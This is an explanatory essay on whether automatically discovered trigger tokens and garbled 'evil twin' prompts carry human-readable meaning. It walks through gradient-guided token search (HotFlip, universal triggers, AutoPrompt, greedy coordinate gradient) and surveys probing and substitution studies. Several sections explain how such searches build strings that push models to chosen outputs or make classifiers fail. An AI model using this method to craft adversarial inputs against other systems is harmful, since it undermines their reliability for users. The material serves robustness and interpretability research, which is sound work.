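# Do automatically discovered trigger tokens carry human-readable meaning?

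## How automated search finds trigger tokens, and what it would mean for them to be readable

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to any sequence of text. It processes text as tokens, the units in its vocabulary, which may be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or digits. A user supplies text, called the prompt, and the model continues it by predicting which tokens are likely to come next.

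People mostly write prompts in ordinary language, but researchers have also written programs that search for prompts by trying out tokens and keeping those that push the model towards a chosen output. These programs often produce text that nobody would write. In an example from *Unnatural language processing* (2023), the model OPT-1.3b names the right continent more often when a place name is followed by "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" than when it is followed by "belongs to the continent of".

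Tokens that a search picks for this reason are called trigger tokens. A prompt made entirely of them is an optimised prompt (some papers say autoprompt), and the output that the search aims for is the target. The question is whether trigger tokens have a meaning that a person could recover, or whether they affect the model in a way that has little to do with what the words mean. In the example, "Antarctica" names a continent, and "Station" may be connected to Antarctic research stations. "Sequels" and "rough" are harder to explain. But people can invent an explanation like this for almost any string of words once they have seen it, so the question needs tests. Understanding those tests requires knowing how the search produces the strings.

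### What the search minimises

Most recent language models are autoregressive, which means that they predict each token from the tokens before it. The probability of an answer a₁a₂…aₘ after a prompt p is then a product of one-token predictions:

P(a₁a₂…aₘ | p) = P(a₁ | p) × P(a₂ | p, a₁) × … × P(aₘ | p, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁)

A masked model, such as BERT, fills in a blank using the text on both sides. Triggers exist for both masked and autoregressive models, but in an autoregressive model every trigger token has to come before the output.

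The search scores each prompt with a single number, the loss, which is lower for better prompts. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the target after prompt p, L(p) = −log P(target | p). The loss is about 2.3 when that probability is 10%, about 0.1 when it is 90%, and zero when it is 100%.

The search target varies between studies. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) looked for tokens that lead a model to the correct label, such as "positive" for a favourable film review. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) looked for prompts that produce one particular continuation, and discarded any that failed to reproduce it exactly. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) had a broader target, a second prompt that would give the same distribution of outputs as an ordinary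 one. When the second prompt looks garbled but still behaves much like the first, they call it an evil twin.

Comparing two spreads of outputs requires a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and the standard one is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler):

KL(f ‖ g) = the average, over outputs x drawn from f, of log f(x) − log g(x)

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose one prompt makes a model answer "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10%, and another makes it give each answer half the time. The divergence from the first to the second is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. In the other direction it is about 0.51, so unlike an ordinary distance, the divergence depends on the order of the two distributions.

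No one can list every text that a model might produce, so Melamed and colleagues estimated the divergence from samples. They drew 100 documents from the model under the original prompt and measured how much less probable each became under the candidate prompt. One of the two terms in that calculation depends only on the original prompt, so it is the same for every candidate and the search can drop it. The remaining term is the sum of −log P(document | p) over the sampled documents, which is the earlier loss with 100 targets instead of one.

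### One round of the search

The model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding. The loss changes smoothly as these numbers change, so one can compute its gradient, which measures how fast the loss rises as each number in the embedding at a given position rises. Computing the gradient requires access to the model's parameters.

Gradient-guided search uses the gradient only to choose which real tokens to try, because ordinary gradient descent would shift the embedding slightly to reduce the loss and leave it at a point that matches no token in the vocabulary. The main steps are as follows.

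1. Fill the trigger positions with arbitrary tokens. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, simply repeated the word "the".
2. Run the prompt through the model, and compute the loss and its gradient g at one position.
3. Score every token in the vocabulary by the dot product of its embedding with g, and shortlist the tokens with the lowest scores.
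4. Put each shortlisted token into the prompt in turn, run the model again and record the true loss.
5. Keep the swap with the lowest loss, then repeat from step 2, at this position or another.

The score in step 3 comes from a straight-line approximation. Write c for the token now in the position, w for a possible replacement, and e(c) and e(w) for their embeddings. Then

L(with w) ≈ L(with c) + [e(w) − e(c)] · g

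The search picks the w that minimises the right-hand side. L(with c) and e(c) · g are the same for every candidate, so this is the w with the smallest e(w) · g, usually the most negative. The sign often confuses readers because some papers minimise a quantity and others maximise one. Shin and colleagues maximise a log-probability, so they take the highest dot products. Others refer to the largest entries of the negative gradient, which are the lowest entries of the gradient.

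Some descriptions use the gradient with respect to a "one-hot" vector, a long list with a 1 at the current token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) explain in *ADAPT* that looking up a token's embedding is equivalent to multiplying its one-hot vector by the table of all embeddings. By the chain rule, the gradient for token w's entry in that vector is again e(w) · g, so the two descriptions give identical scores.

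Automated search uses the gradient because it saves computation. One vocabulary that Melamed and colleagues worked with has 32,000 tokens, and testing each of them at one position would take 32,000 runs of the model. The gradient gives a rough score for all of them after one run forwards and one backwards. The scores are rough because the approximation holds for small changes, and swapping one token for another is often a large change, which is why step 4 includes a second set of runs.

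A toy case with invented numbers shows both stages. Let the prompt consist of one trigger token followed by "Tomorrow we expect", and let the target be "rain". The position currently holds "the", with embedding (1, 1), and the loss is 2.3, so the model gives "rain" a probability of 10%. The gradient at that position is g = (1, −0.5). The dot product for "the" is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and three candidates compare with it like this:

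| Candidate | Embedding | Dot product with g | Estimated change in loss | Estimated loss | True loss when run | Probability of "rain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| umbrella | (−0.5, 0.4) | −0.7 | −1.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 20% |
| ilst | (0, 1) | −0.5 | −1.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 30% |
| Tuesday | (2, 0) | 2.0 | +1.5 | 3.8 | not run | – |

With a shortlist of two, the gradient ranking eliminates "Tuesday" and puts "umbrella" first. But when the model runs on both remaining candidates, the fragment "ilst" has a loss of 1.2 and "umbrella" has a loss of 1.6, so the search keeps "ilst". A person would have picked "umbrella", but the search compares only the losses.

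### Why the formula is indifferent to readability

The search tries to find the token sequence p, of a chosen length, that minimises −log P(target | p). It ignores P(p), the probability of the prompt itself as a piece of text. *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) argues that this omission produces unreadable prompts. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a prompt given a target is proportional to P(target | p) × P(p). Leaving out P(p) amounts to assuming that every string of tokens is equally plausible to begin with, so that "ilst ilst ilst" is as plausible as a well-formed question. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ ten-token strings, and only a tiny fraction of them are sensible English.

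This seems right as an account of why the output can look like gibberish, but it is a weaker guide to whether the gibberish means anything. The formula neither rewards nor penalises readability, so a meaningful word will survive if it lowers the loss more than the other candidates do. A recognisable, relevant word in a trigger is therefore some evidence about the model. An odd token is much weaker evidence, because it might have an important effect that people cannot see, or it might just have been good enough in the round when the search picked it.

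Two practical details make the results even less readable. The number of positions is usually fixed in advance, and the search must fill every one even if three tokens would have been enough. Some researchers also exclude the most readable answers. Wallace and colleagues blocked a list of sentiment words so that the search could not return a trigger like "amazing", and in their fact-retrieval task Shin and colleagues blocked proper nouns and any token that was a correct answer in the training data, to stop the prompt from "cheating". Both decisions were sensible given the purposes of the studies, but they excluded the clearest cases of a trigger resembling its target, so the strings in these papers are not a fair sample of what an unrestricted search would find.

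### From HotFlip to greedy coordinate gradient

The gradient-scored swap goes back to *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which appeared at a conference in 2018. *HotFlip* attacks classifiers that process text character by character, looking for swaps that raise the loss in order to find the smallest edit that causes a mistake. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" moves a news item about Soweto from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech" at 95%.

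Wallace and colleagues used the method in 2019 to find triggers that work on any input. They averaged the gradient over a batch of examples and ran a beam search, which keeps several promising candidates at once. Placing the words "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of favourable film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%.

AutoPrompt (2020) used the technique to get correct answers from masked language models. The trigger positions start as blanks, and the search fills them with tokens that raise the probability of the correct label. On a standard set of film reviews, the resulting prompts brought the RoBERTa model to 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for a prompt that Shin and colleagues wrote by hand. The paper lists the prompts' lack of interpretability among the method's drawbacks.

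Most later studies use greedy coordinate gradient, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. It differs from earlier versions mainly by considering swaps at every position in the same round. Rakotonirina and colleagues, for example, used ten trigger positions. In each round, they shortlisted 256 tokens for each position, drew 256 single-token swaps at random from the resulting 2,560, tested them all and kept the best one. They ran at most 50 rounds, so they tested no more than 12,800 prompts per target. The search returns a string that worked, but there is little reason to think it is the best possible or that a second run would find the same one.

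The algorithm works the same way whatever the loss measures, and people have used it for different purposes. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) uses it to find a text prompt that matches a given picture. Cardoso and colleagues compare it with other methods for finding text that strongly activates a chosen direction in a model's internal representations, as a way of learning what that direction encodes.

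### Four senses of "carries meaning"

People who disagree about whether triggers are readable are sometimes answering different questions. "Readable" could mean at least four things, and each needs a different test.

The simplest kind of readable meaning is a lexical relation, where the trigger shares a word, a word piece or a spelling with the target or the original prompt. For example, one evil twin of "Name two ways to aerate soil" contains "aerate soil" intact. One can test for this by counting the overlap between the strings, preferably alongside the overlap with unrelated prompts, because common fragments will match by chance. The count is informative only if the search did not start from text that already contained the shared words, and it cannot show that those words cause the trigger's effect.

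Words have a semantic relation when they are related in meaning but not in form. When Shin and colleagues searched for a prompt that would elicit the position an athlete plays, the result included "striker", "ice", "baseman" and "defensive". Such closeness can be measured with word vectors, which are lists of numbers computed so that words with similar uses get similar lists. Rakotonirina and colleagues used word vectors less directly, in a way I find more convincing than judging a trigger by eye.

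Researchers replaced the token at each position in turn with each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens from a large text collection, and noted which substitutes left the model's continuation unchanged. These substitutes form the token's equivalent set. If a token works because of its meaning, the set should consist of words with related meanings. If the words are unrelated, the position probably needs a token, but the particular word matters little. The method can't assess tokens such as digits and code fragments, for which reliable word vectors are hard to find.

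Trigger tokens might also contribute separately to the output, as words do in a sentence, or the string might work only as a whole, like a password. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, test for separate contributions by deletion. A token's influence score is the KL divergence between the model's outputs with the token present and with it removed:

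influence of token i = KL(p ‖ p without token i)

A high score shows that the token matters but not why, since deleting one character of a password also ruins it. A low score can also mislead, because if two tokens do the same job, removing either one may change nothing, and both will look useless. Replacing a token is more telling if the output changes in a corresponding way, which does not happen when a character in a password is replaced. In one of Rakotonirina and colleagues' examples, swapping "mushrooms" for "face" in a garbled prompt changes the continuation from one about the colour of a mushroom to one about the colour of a face.

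In the last sense, a prompt is readable if a person can tell which of its tokens matter. Rakotonirina and colleagues marked every token in their own optimised prompts as important or unimportant, then compared the marks with the number of working substitutes for each token. They could see the continuation as they marked, which made the task easier. Asking people to guess a hidden continuation would be a harder test, and closer to what most of us mean by reading.

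A trigger can pass some of these tests and fail others. It may contain a word copied from the original prompt that can be removed without weakening the trigger, or a bracket that has a large influence despite being unrelated in meaning to anything. Much of the disagreement in the literature arises because writers have different tests in mind, and they take broadly three positions.

Melamed and colleagues argue in the evil-twins paper that trigger tokens are unreadable, since a prompt can be unintelligible to people and still have nearly the same effect as a natural one. Rakotonirina and colleagues find them partly readable, because some of the influential tokens have a recognisable link to the output, while much of the gibberish can be replaced or has no effect. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) argues that the strings have content which models can extract and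 use even where people see only noise.

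## The case that trigger tokens are unreadable

People who think trigger tokens are unreadable argue that a prompt can work without being intelligible to people, so it is a mistake to look for a message in it. They don't have to believe that the tokens are random. Two bodies of evidence support their view. Some garbled prompts reproduce the effect of an ordinary prompt better than a fluent paraphrase does, and garbled prompts also produce different activity inside the model than ordinary prompts do, even when the answers agree.

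### Garbled prompts that beat a paraphrase

The best-known behavioural evidence comes from evil twins. To find each twin, Melamed and colleagues sampled 100 documents from a model given the original prompt, then searched for the prompt that made those documents most probable, a maximum-likelihood problem. The objective doesn't require the twin to resemble the original prompt or to have anything in common with the documents.

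For comparison, GPT-4 was shown the same documents and asked for short prompts that could have produced them. The test used Vicuna-7b and 100 prompts from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for training chat models.

For the original prompt "Offer an opinion on the problems that could arise from using AI", GPT-4 suggested "What are some issues that might be caused by the use of AI?", which has a KL divergence of 14.0 from the original. The evil twin mixes a few English words with fragments like "Hay jy" and "vil", and its divergence is 4.3. For "Describe the star formation process", GPT-4's "What leads to the creation of new stars?" scored 16.3, while the twin "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect" scored 4.4.

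For 92 of the 100 prompts, searches that began from GPT-4's suggestion ended up closer to the original than the suggestion was. Searches that began from arbitrary tokens beat GPT-4's suggestion for 54 prompts, so the two were about level. Many of the twins also work on models other than Vicuna.

These results suggest that a prompt affects a model through more than the meaning people find in it. The garbled string is a better substitute for the original instruction than GPT-4's question about new stars, even though the question means almost the same thing as the instruction.

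A divergence of 4.3 means that a typical sampled document is about 74 times less probable under the twin than under the original prompt, since e^4.3 ≈ 74. For GPT-4's version, with a divergence of 14.0, the factor is about 1.2 million. These factors are large because small differences multiply over every token. In a 100-token document, a divergence of 4.3 amounts to about 4% less probability per token, and 14.0 to about 13% less.

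A score that adds up small differences in this way is sensitive to wording as well as meaning, so a paraphrase can score badly even if it preserves the meaning. "Calculate 7 multiplied by 5" has a divergence of 4.7 from "Calculate 7 times 5", although the two mean the same thing. This is probably because models tend to repeat the phrasing of a question in their answers, so a synonym in the prompt changes the probability of many words in the response.

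GPT-4 was also a fairly weak baseline. It made five suggestions for each prompt and the researchers picked one at random, whereas the search tested many candidates directly on the score. In another draw for the star prompt, GPT-4's suggestion was "What is the star formation process?", which scored 0.7, much better than the twin's 4.4. So there was a readable prompt with almost the same effect, and the comparison mostly shows that a long search finds better prompts than a single guess does.

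It is also worth asking how close the twins are in absolute terms. One of the reasons that Melamed and colleagues give for using the KL divergence is Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much two prompts can disagree about the probability of any set of outputs:

largest disagreement ≤ √(KL / 2)

Probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the inequality is informative only when the divergence is below 2. At 4.3, the right-hand side is about 1.5, so the bound is uninformative. One of the published twins, for a prompt about a car-sharing platform, has a divergence of 1.6, which is low enough to be informative. Other searches failed, including one that started from GPT-4's suggestion and got no lower than 43.3 for an instruction to rewrite a sentence about a lost key in the passive voice.

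The evil twins show that a prompt can steer a model towards roughly the same outputs as an ordinary instruction without being grammatical, or even mostly made of words. But this finding is about whole prompts, and a string that makes no sense as a sentence can still contain tokens whose meaning a person would recognise.

### The words that the twins keep

The figure that introduces the evil twins supports the objection. The twin of "Name two ways to aerate soil" is "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", and the twin of a prompt asking for associations with the word "eternity" contains both "associations" and "eternity". A person who saw only the first twin could make a good guess at the subject of the answer. Melamed and colleagues call the twins unintelligible based on how they look, which is too strong for these two.

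But the shared words could be left over from GPT-4's suggestion, which already contained them and was the starting point for the search. The "eternity" twin has quotation marks around that word, as GPT-4's version did and the original did not.

The reply doesn't fully answer the objection. GPT-4's suggestion for the soil prompt was "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", and the search kept only "aerate soil" and added "két ways". "Két" is Hungarian for "two", so the search recovered "two ways" from the original prompt, which GPT-4's suggestion had left out. Similarly, when a search for "Calculate 7 times 5" started from arbitrary tokens, the result included "Seven", "times" and "fünf", which is German for "five".

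These two readings are unusually specific, though post-hoc readings of gibberish deserve suspicion. A number word in the right place is much harder to dismiss as coincidence than a vague association between "Station" and Antarctica. The readings also suggest that some text that looks like noise to an English speaker is a translation, so whether a twin is intelligible depends partly on which languages the reader knows.

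There is also some evidence that the shared words help. When the searches for the soil and eternity prompts began from arbitrary tokens, the results contained neither "aerate soil" nor "eternity" and scored 23.2 and 19.2. These scores are worse than those of GPT-4's fluent suggestions (19.4 and 12.9) and far worse than those of the twins that kept the words (3.7 and 3.9). This comparison can't isolate the effect of the words, because starting from a sensible sentence has other advantages too.

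The shared words show that part of a twin is readable, but not that the rest of the string has no effect. Melamed and colleagues considered whether a few relevant words account for the whole effect. They rejected this explanation after replacing individual tokens with an "unknown" marker, which usually disturbed the twins more than the original prompts. An important part of a twin may therefore still be unreadable.

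### Different activity for the same answer

Evidence from inside the model could still support the stronger claim. If garbled prompts activate different parts of the network than ordinary text does, the model may not process them as language, and a recognisable word in them might be there for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

For *Unnatural language processing*, researchers investigated this in two models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, using fact-retrieval tasks such as naming the continent of a place. They compared prompts by human writers with five-token prompts from AutoPrompt. They also included "continuous" prompts, which are sequences of five vectors that the search adjusts freely, so they correspond to no tokens at all and nobody could read them even in principle. The averages for the larger model were:

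| Measure (OPT-1.3b) | Human prompts | Trigger tokens | Continuous prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8% | 46.1% | 58.0% |
| Perplexity of the prompt | 400 | 30,300 | not computed |
| Share of positions needed to cover 90% of attention | 30.8% | 28.7% | 29.4% |
| Entropy of the output | 4.7 | 3.9 | 2.1 |

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to the model. A value of 400 corresponds to a choice among 400 equally likely tokens at every step, so the trigger tokens were extremely improbable as text. They still produced more correct answers, which supports the view that a prompt can work without resembling the model's training data.

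The attention result is less impressive. A model uses attention to weigh other tokens as it processes each one, and a smaller percentage means that it concentrates on fewer of them. In OPT-350m the percentage fell from 34.4% for human prompts to 30.0% for trigger tokens. In OPT-1.3b the gap was about two points, while individual prompts of both kinds ranged from about 17% to about 85%. The researchers suggest that the search may put useful information in only some of the trigger's five positions. The rest would then be padding, which would make the trigger partly unreadable.

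The model's next-token predictions had lower entropy with trigger tokens than with human prompts, meaning that its probability was concentrated on fewer tokens. But the search had tuned the trigger tokens on up to 1,000 examples of each relation to raise the probability of the correct answer, while the human prompts had no such tuning. A readable prompt tuned the same way might also give low entropy, so the difference could come from the optimisation and have little to do with whether the prompt is readable.

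The main finding concerns the units in the model's feed-forward layers, which earlier research had linked to stored facts. The researchers counted a unit as active for a prompt if its value was above zero for more than 20% of the subjects they inserted, and then compared the sets of active units for two prompts A and B:

overlap = (units active for both A and B) / (units active for A, B or both)

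If two prompts each activate 300 units and share 100 of them, the overlap is 100/500, or 20%. The average overlap was 33% to 66% for prompts of the same type and 13% to 26% for prompts of different types. Linear classifiers could also distinguish the types at every layer, including on tasks left out of their training data.

The separation seems to be a matter of degree. The overlap between prompt types tended to be higher in the larger model. The classifiers could generally distinguish trigger tokens from continuous prompts more easily than from human ones, so in this respect the garbled text was closer to ordinary language than to the other machine-made prompts.

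The researchers then picked units that one type of prompt activated often and the others rarely, and that strongly influenced the output. To see what these units normally respond to, they ran Wikipedia text through the model and found the tokens that activated each unit most. In OPT-350m, the units typical of human prompts responded to words such as "why", "does" and "noticed", while those typical of trigger tokens responded to many programming terms, including "iterator", "filename" and "json".

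This is probably the best internal evidence for unreadability, because it is hard to see what a unit that responds to "json" contributes to naming a continent. The researchers say they don't know either, but conjecture that accidental connections formed during training nudge the model towards the right kind of answer. The sample is tiny, with only four units in each model meeting the criteria for trigger tokens, although the researchers report similar results with looser criteria. In OPT-1.3b, the associated tokens also included many ordinary words, such as "early", "complex" and "capital", while grammatical words remained scarce.

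A control experiment rules out an extreme version of this view, that a search with access to the parameters can force almost any output from any network. When the researchers ran AutoPrompt on three untrained copies of OPT-1.3b with random parameters, the resulting prompts scored 0% on nearly every task. The trigger tokens therefore exploit something the model learned from text.

### Telling the prompts apart

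In their 2025 paper, Melamed and colleagues looked for the same separation in 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to predict whether a prompt was natural or optimised.

At each layer, the researchers recorded the activations at the prompt's last token. They ranked the individual numbers in those activations, which they call features, by how far their averages differed between the two kinds of prompt:

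difference for feature j = average of j over natural prompts − average of j over optimised prompts

They then gave the classifier only the top few features, which is why they call the probes sparse. The probes were still highly accurate. As a check, the researchers trained other probes to separate one set of natural prompts from another, and natural prompts from random ones. These probes did little better than guessing.

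The second check is surprising because the random prompts, if they were strings of arbitrary tokens, were presumably as unreadable as the optimised ones, so a probe that detected unreadability should have picked them out. The successful probes may have detected some other by-product of the search. They may have responded to the last token, since some of the optimised prompts end in odd clusters of punctuation such as "?)." where the originals end in a full stop. They may also have responded to rare tokens, because the search tends to choose tokens that are uncommon in the training data.

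Even a perfect probe would not show that optimised prompts lack meaning. Suppose that a model's activation consists of two numbers, one for the subject of the prompt and one for its style, and that three prompts give these values:

| Prompt | Subject | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Natural prompt about soil | 1 | 0 |
| Garbled prompt about soil | 1 | 5 |
| Natural prompt about stars | −1 | 0 |

A probe that uses the second number will always separate garbled from natural prompts. Yet the two soil prompts have exactly the same value for their subject, and the later layers could use that value in the same way for both. A probe could presumably also learn to distinguish French from English, but that wouldn't make the French sentences meaningless. Melamed and colleagues themselves point out that the distinguishable representations still lead to similar outputs.

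A more relevant test would train a probe to recognise the subject of natural prompts and then apply it to garbled ones. If the probe still detected "soil", the two kinds of prompt would share content despite their different styles. If it failed, the case for unreadability would be stronger, though the content might still be present in another form. Either result would need some caution, given the results from OPT-1.3b. Among pairs of human prompts, the overlap in active units correlated at 0.60 with how often the prompts led to the same answer, but between human prompts and trigger tokens the correlation was only 0.13. The amount of shared activity is therefore a poor guide to whether a human prompt and trigger tokens lead to the same answer.

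Melamed and colleagues tested whether optimised prompts depend on their separate features. They set the most distinctive features to zero, one layer at a time, and checked the effect on the ten most probable next tokens. They expected this to damage predictions from optimised prompts more than those from natural prompts, since earlier studies had found optimised prompts fragile to token changes. Zeroing these features did more damage than zeroing random ones, but at most layers it affected both kinds of prompt about as much. The first and last layers were exceptions in some models.

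This is evidence against the idea that garbled prompts work through a private channel, because blocking such a channel should leave ordinary prompts mostly unharmed. It isn't conclusive, because the ranking favours features whose averages differ a lot, and these may just be features with large values that the model needs for all kinds of text. A channel could also be spread over many features or layers, so blocking a small part of it at one layer would have a limited effect.

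In the last experiment, Melamed and colleagues compared the model's predictions for each optimised prompt and its natural counterpart at every layer. A model normally converts its activations into token probabilities only after the final layer, but applying the same conversion at an earlier layer shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. They applied it at the last token of each prompt and computed the KL divergence between the two predictions at each layer.

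In models further trained to follow instructions, the two predictions were fairly close in the first layers, diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few. In base models, which lack that training, the predictions tended to differ more at the start but converged just as sharply at the end.

To a defender of unreadability, this looks like the model processing two prompts differently and reaching a similar output. The convergence is expected, because the search selected optimised prompts for having similar outputs and the researchers discarded any with a final divergence above 10. The gap in the middle layers is more interesting, but it needs a comparison with pairs of natural prompts. A question in English and its Hungarian translation might also diverge and then converge, in which case the gap would reflect a difference in form between two prompts with the same meaning.

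## The case that trigger tokens are partly readable

People who think trigger tokens are partly readable agree that the strings aren't sentences, but argue that the tokens that matter most tend to have a recognisable connection to the output. Supporting this view requires evidence that a trigger contains relevant words and that it works because of them.

### One-word triggers and dataset bias

Some of the earliest evidence comes from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for training and testing classifiers. Each pair has a premise, such as "A man is playing a guitar on stage", and a hypothesis, such as "A man is playing music". The right label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the two conflict, and "neutral" otherwise.

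Wallace and colleagues searched for single words that would cause mistakes when placed in front of any hypothesis. Adding "championship" cut the average accuracy of three models on entailment pairs from 89.94% to 0.55%, and adding "nobody" cut it to about 0.2%. The search used gradients from only two of the models, but the words worked about as well on the third.

In one of the models, "nobody" turned 99% of the entailment pairs into contradictions, while "championship" turned 98% of them into neutral pairs. A link between "nobody" and contradiction is easy to see, but "championship" has no obvious connection with neutrality. Wallace and colleagues explain both with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often a word occurs with a label than it would by chance:

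PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The fraction inside the logarithm equals p(label | word) / p(label). Suppose a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, but 90% of those containing a particular word are. The PMI of that word with "contradiction" is then log(0.9/0.333), or about 1. If the word were equally common under every label, its PMI would be zero.

The researchers ranked every word in SNLI by its PMI with each label, after adding 100 to the counts so that rare words wouldn't get extreme scores. They then looked up ten trigger words for each label. These are some of the results, where a percentile of 100 marks the word most typical of the label:

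| Label that the search aimed for | Trigger words and their PMI percentiles |
|---|---|
| Contradiction | nobody (100.0), sleeping (99.99), cats (99.99), aliens (99.36), none (97.11) |
| Neutral | winning (100.0), vacation (99.99), joyously (99.78), underpaid (75.24), adoptive (27.23) |
| Entailment | least (99.99), near (99.95), not (95.63), environments (30.84), conspicuous (22.10) |

All ten contradiction words were above the 97th percentile, compared with eight of the neutral words and four of the entailment words. The pattern probably reflects how people write the hypotheses. They can easily contradict a description of people doing something by writing that the people are sleeping or that nobody is there. A neutral hypothesis usually adds a detail that the premise leaves out, such as a vacation or a win.

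Wallace and colleagues also used words with the highest PMI for contradiction as triggers, without any search, which is a more convincing test than matching words after the fact. In one model, "no" cut accuracy on entailment pairs to 2.26% and "tv" cut it to 1.45%.

The search was much less successful at pushing pairs towards entailment. The best words lowered accuracy on contradiction pairs by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, and in the one model with a published breakdown, nearly all of the wrong predictions were "neutral". The researchers suspect that the models treat shared words as a sign of entailment. A trigger can't take advantage of this because a single fixed word can't increase the overlap with every premise.

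These triggers are readable mostly to someone who has the word counts. A person who knew only English might guess that "nobody" suggests contradiction, but would be unlikely to guess the same of "tv", and would probably assign "not" to the wrong label. The setting also favours readability, because the search chose from whole words and the models had learned their task from SNLI alone. With a general language model, a reader has no single small dataset in which to look up the explanation.

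### Words that surround an answer

Wallace and colleagues did a similar experiment with SQuAD, a dataset of questions that a model answers by marking a stretch of text in a passage. They put a trigger in front of every passage. Each trigger contained a fixed wrong answer, such as "january 2014" for "when" questions and "new york" for "where" questions, and they used a search to find the words around it.

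One trigger for "when" questions was "its time about january 2014 when may did british", after an opening semicolon. One for "where" questions included "where new york may area where they". Words like "time", "when", "area" and "where" have an obvious connection to the type of question, while "british" doesn't. The table shows how often a model called BiDAF gave exactly the planted answer:

| Text in front of the passage | "When" questions | "Where" questions |
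|---|---|---|
| The planted answer alone | 28.6% | 16.9% |
| The answer among words with high PMI | 29.1% | 19.9% |
| The answer among words from the search | 44.0% | 46.7% |

For the middle row, the researchers counted which words tend to occur within four tokens of the answers to each type of question. They built 20 triggers at random from the ten highest-scoring words and reported the best, which was only slightly better than the bare answer. So unlike in SNLI, word associations explain some of the search's choices but little of their effect. "Since" is among the words most typical of the text just before the answer to a "when" question. But a trigger from another search also included "bani" and "evergreen", which never occur near such answers.

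When the researchers shortened every question to just "when?" or "where?", the triggers worked on BiDAF every time. They also worked with "april 2015" or "los angeles" as the planted answer. The models seem to select a date or a place that appears in a suitable context and to make too little use of the rest of the question. People can understand that strategy even if some of the trigger's words make no sense to them.

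The less readable tokens may partly reflect quirks of one model. Removing any single token weakened the triggers on BiDAF, but trimming one trigger to "where new york where where where" raised its success rate from 30.7% to 51.3% on a model with different word vectors.

### Fact-retrieval prompts

AutoPrompt's fact-retrieval prompts bring the question closer to modern language models, because BERT and RoBERTa had learned from large amounts of general text. Each prompt consists of a subject, such as a person's name, followed by five trigger tokens and a blank for the answer. Shin and colleagues list examples for 15 relations, some of which resemble the relation much more than others:

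| Relation | Trigger tokens | Model | Correct first choices | BERT with a handwritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native language | PA communerug speaks proper | BERT | 84.9% | 74.5% |
| Instrument played | playingdrum concertoative electric | BERT | 42.7% | 18.9% |
| Field of work | 1830 dissertation applying mathsucci | RoBERTa | 0.2% | 11.5% |
| Capital of | boasts native territory traditionally called | BERT | 63.3% | 81.1% |
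| Owner | is hindwings mainline architecture within | BERT | 47.0% | 36.7% |
| Subclass of | is î adequately termed coated | BERT | 55.7% | 31.0% |

The prompts for native language and instruments contain words that a person might have chosen, and both perform better than the handwritten version. These words can't simply be leaked answers, because the search couldn't select correct answers from the training data as trigger tokens.

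But a prompt's resemblance to its relation does not reliably predict how well it works. The prompt for field of work contains "dissertation" and "applying math", which fit the relation well, yet RoBERTa almost never answered correctly with it. The prompt for owners mentions the hindwings of an insect and still works better than "is owned by". Readability can also vary between searches for the same relation. When Shin and colleagues gave BERT a supporting sentence along with the native-language question, the search returned "speaks airfield dripping % of", in which only "speaks" has a clear connection to the relation.

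Shin and colleagues noticed that RoBERTa's prompts tended to contain more irrelevant words than BERT's. RoBERTa was also less accurate than BERT on the facts used to compare them (40.0% versus 45.2%). This fits the idea that relevant words help, but two models are too few to establish it, and the researchers judged relevance by eye.

These examples leave the main question open, because nobody had tested which tokens were responsible for the answers. In the native-language prompt, "speaks" alone might produce the answer, or "communerug" might matter just as much.

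### Replacing every token

Rakotonirina and colleagues ran such a test in *Evil twins are not that evil*, which they presented at the BlackboxNLP workshop in November 2025. The title is a reply to Melamed and colleagues, who had described evil twins as uninterpretable.

The main experiment used 208 prompts of ten tokens each for Pythia-6.9B, an autoregressive model with public training data. To choose the targets, the researchers had the model continue passages from Wikipedia, always taking the most probable next token. They discarded continuations that were too close to the real text, because the model might have memorised them. They measured closeness with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how much two texts share word sequences. The final targets averaged about eight tokens.

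Some of the resulting prompts read almost like telegrams. For example, "stylish 1876 painting escaped creditors Anne decides" leads to the continuation "to sell it to pay off her debts". Others are harder to follow, such as "tables Its 590 chapel wide Rosadian", which leads to a sentence about the largest marble floor in the world.

The researchers first deleted the tokens they could remove without changing the output. They then tried 10,000 candidates in place of each remaining token to find its equivalent set (the substitutes that leave the continuation unchanged). A prompt with eight tokens left therefore needed 80,000 runs.

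The median token had only 15 working substitutes among the 10,000 candidates, or 0.15%. The average was 302.8 because a minority of tokens had hundreds or thousands of substitutes. About 24% of the tokens had none. Words and word pieces were harder to replace, with a median of 9 substitutes, than digits, punctuation and code fragments, with a median of 73.5.

A small set shows that the particular token matters, though the test is strict. One substitution counted as a failure because it changed "the American Revolutionary War" to "the Revolutionary War", even though the meaning hardly changed. The sets would be larger if the test allowed small differences in wording.

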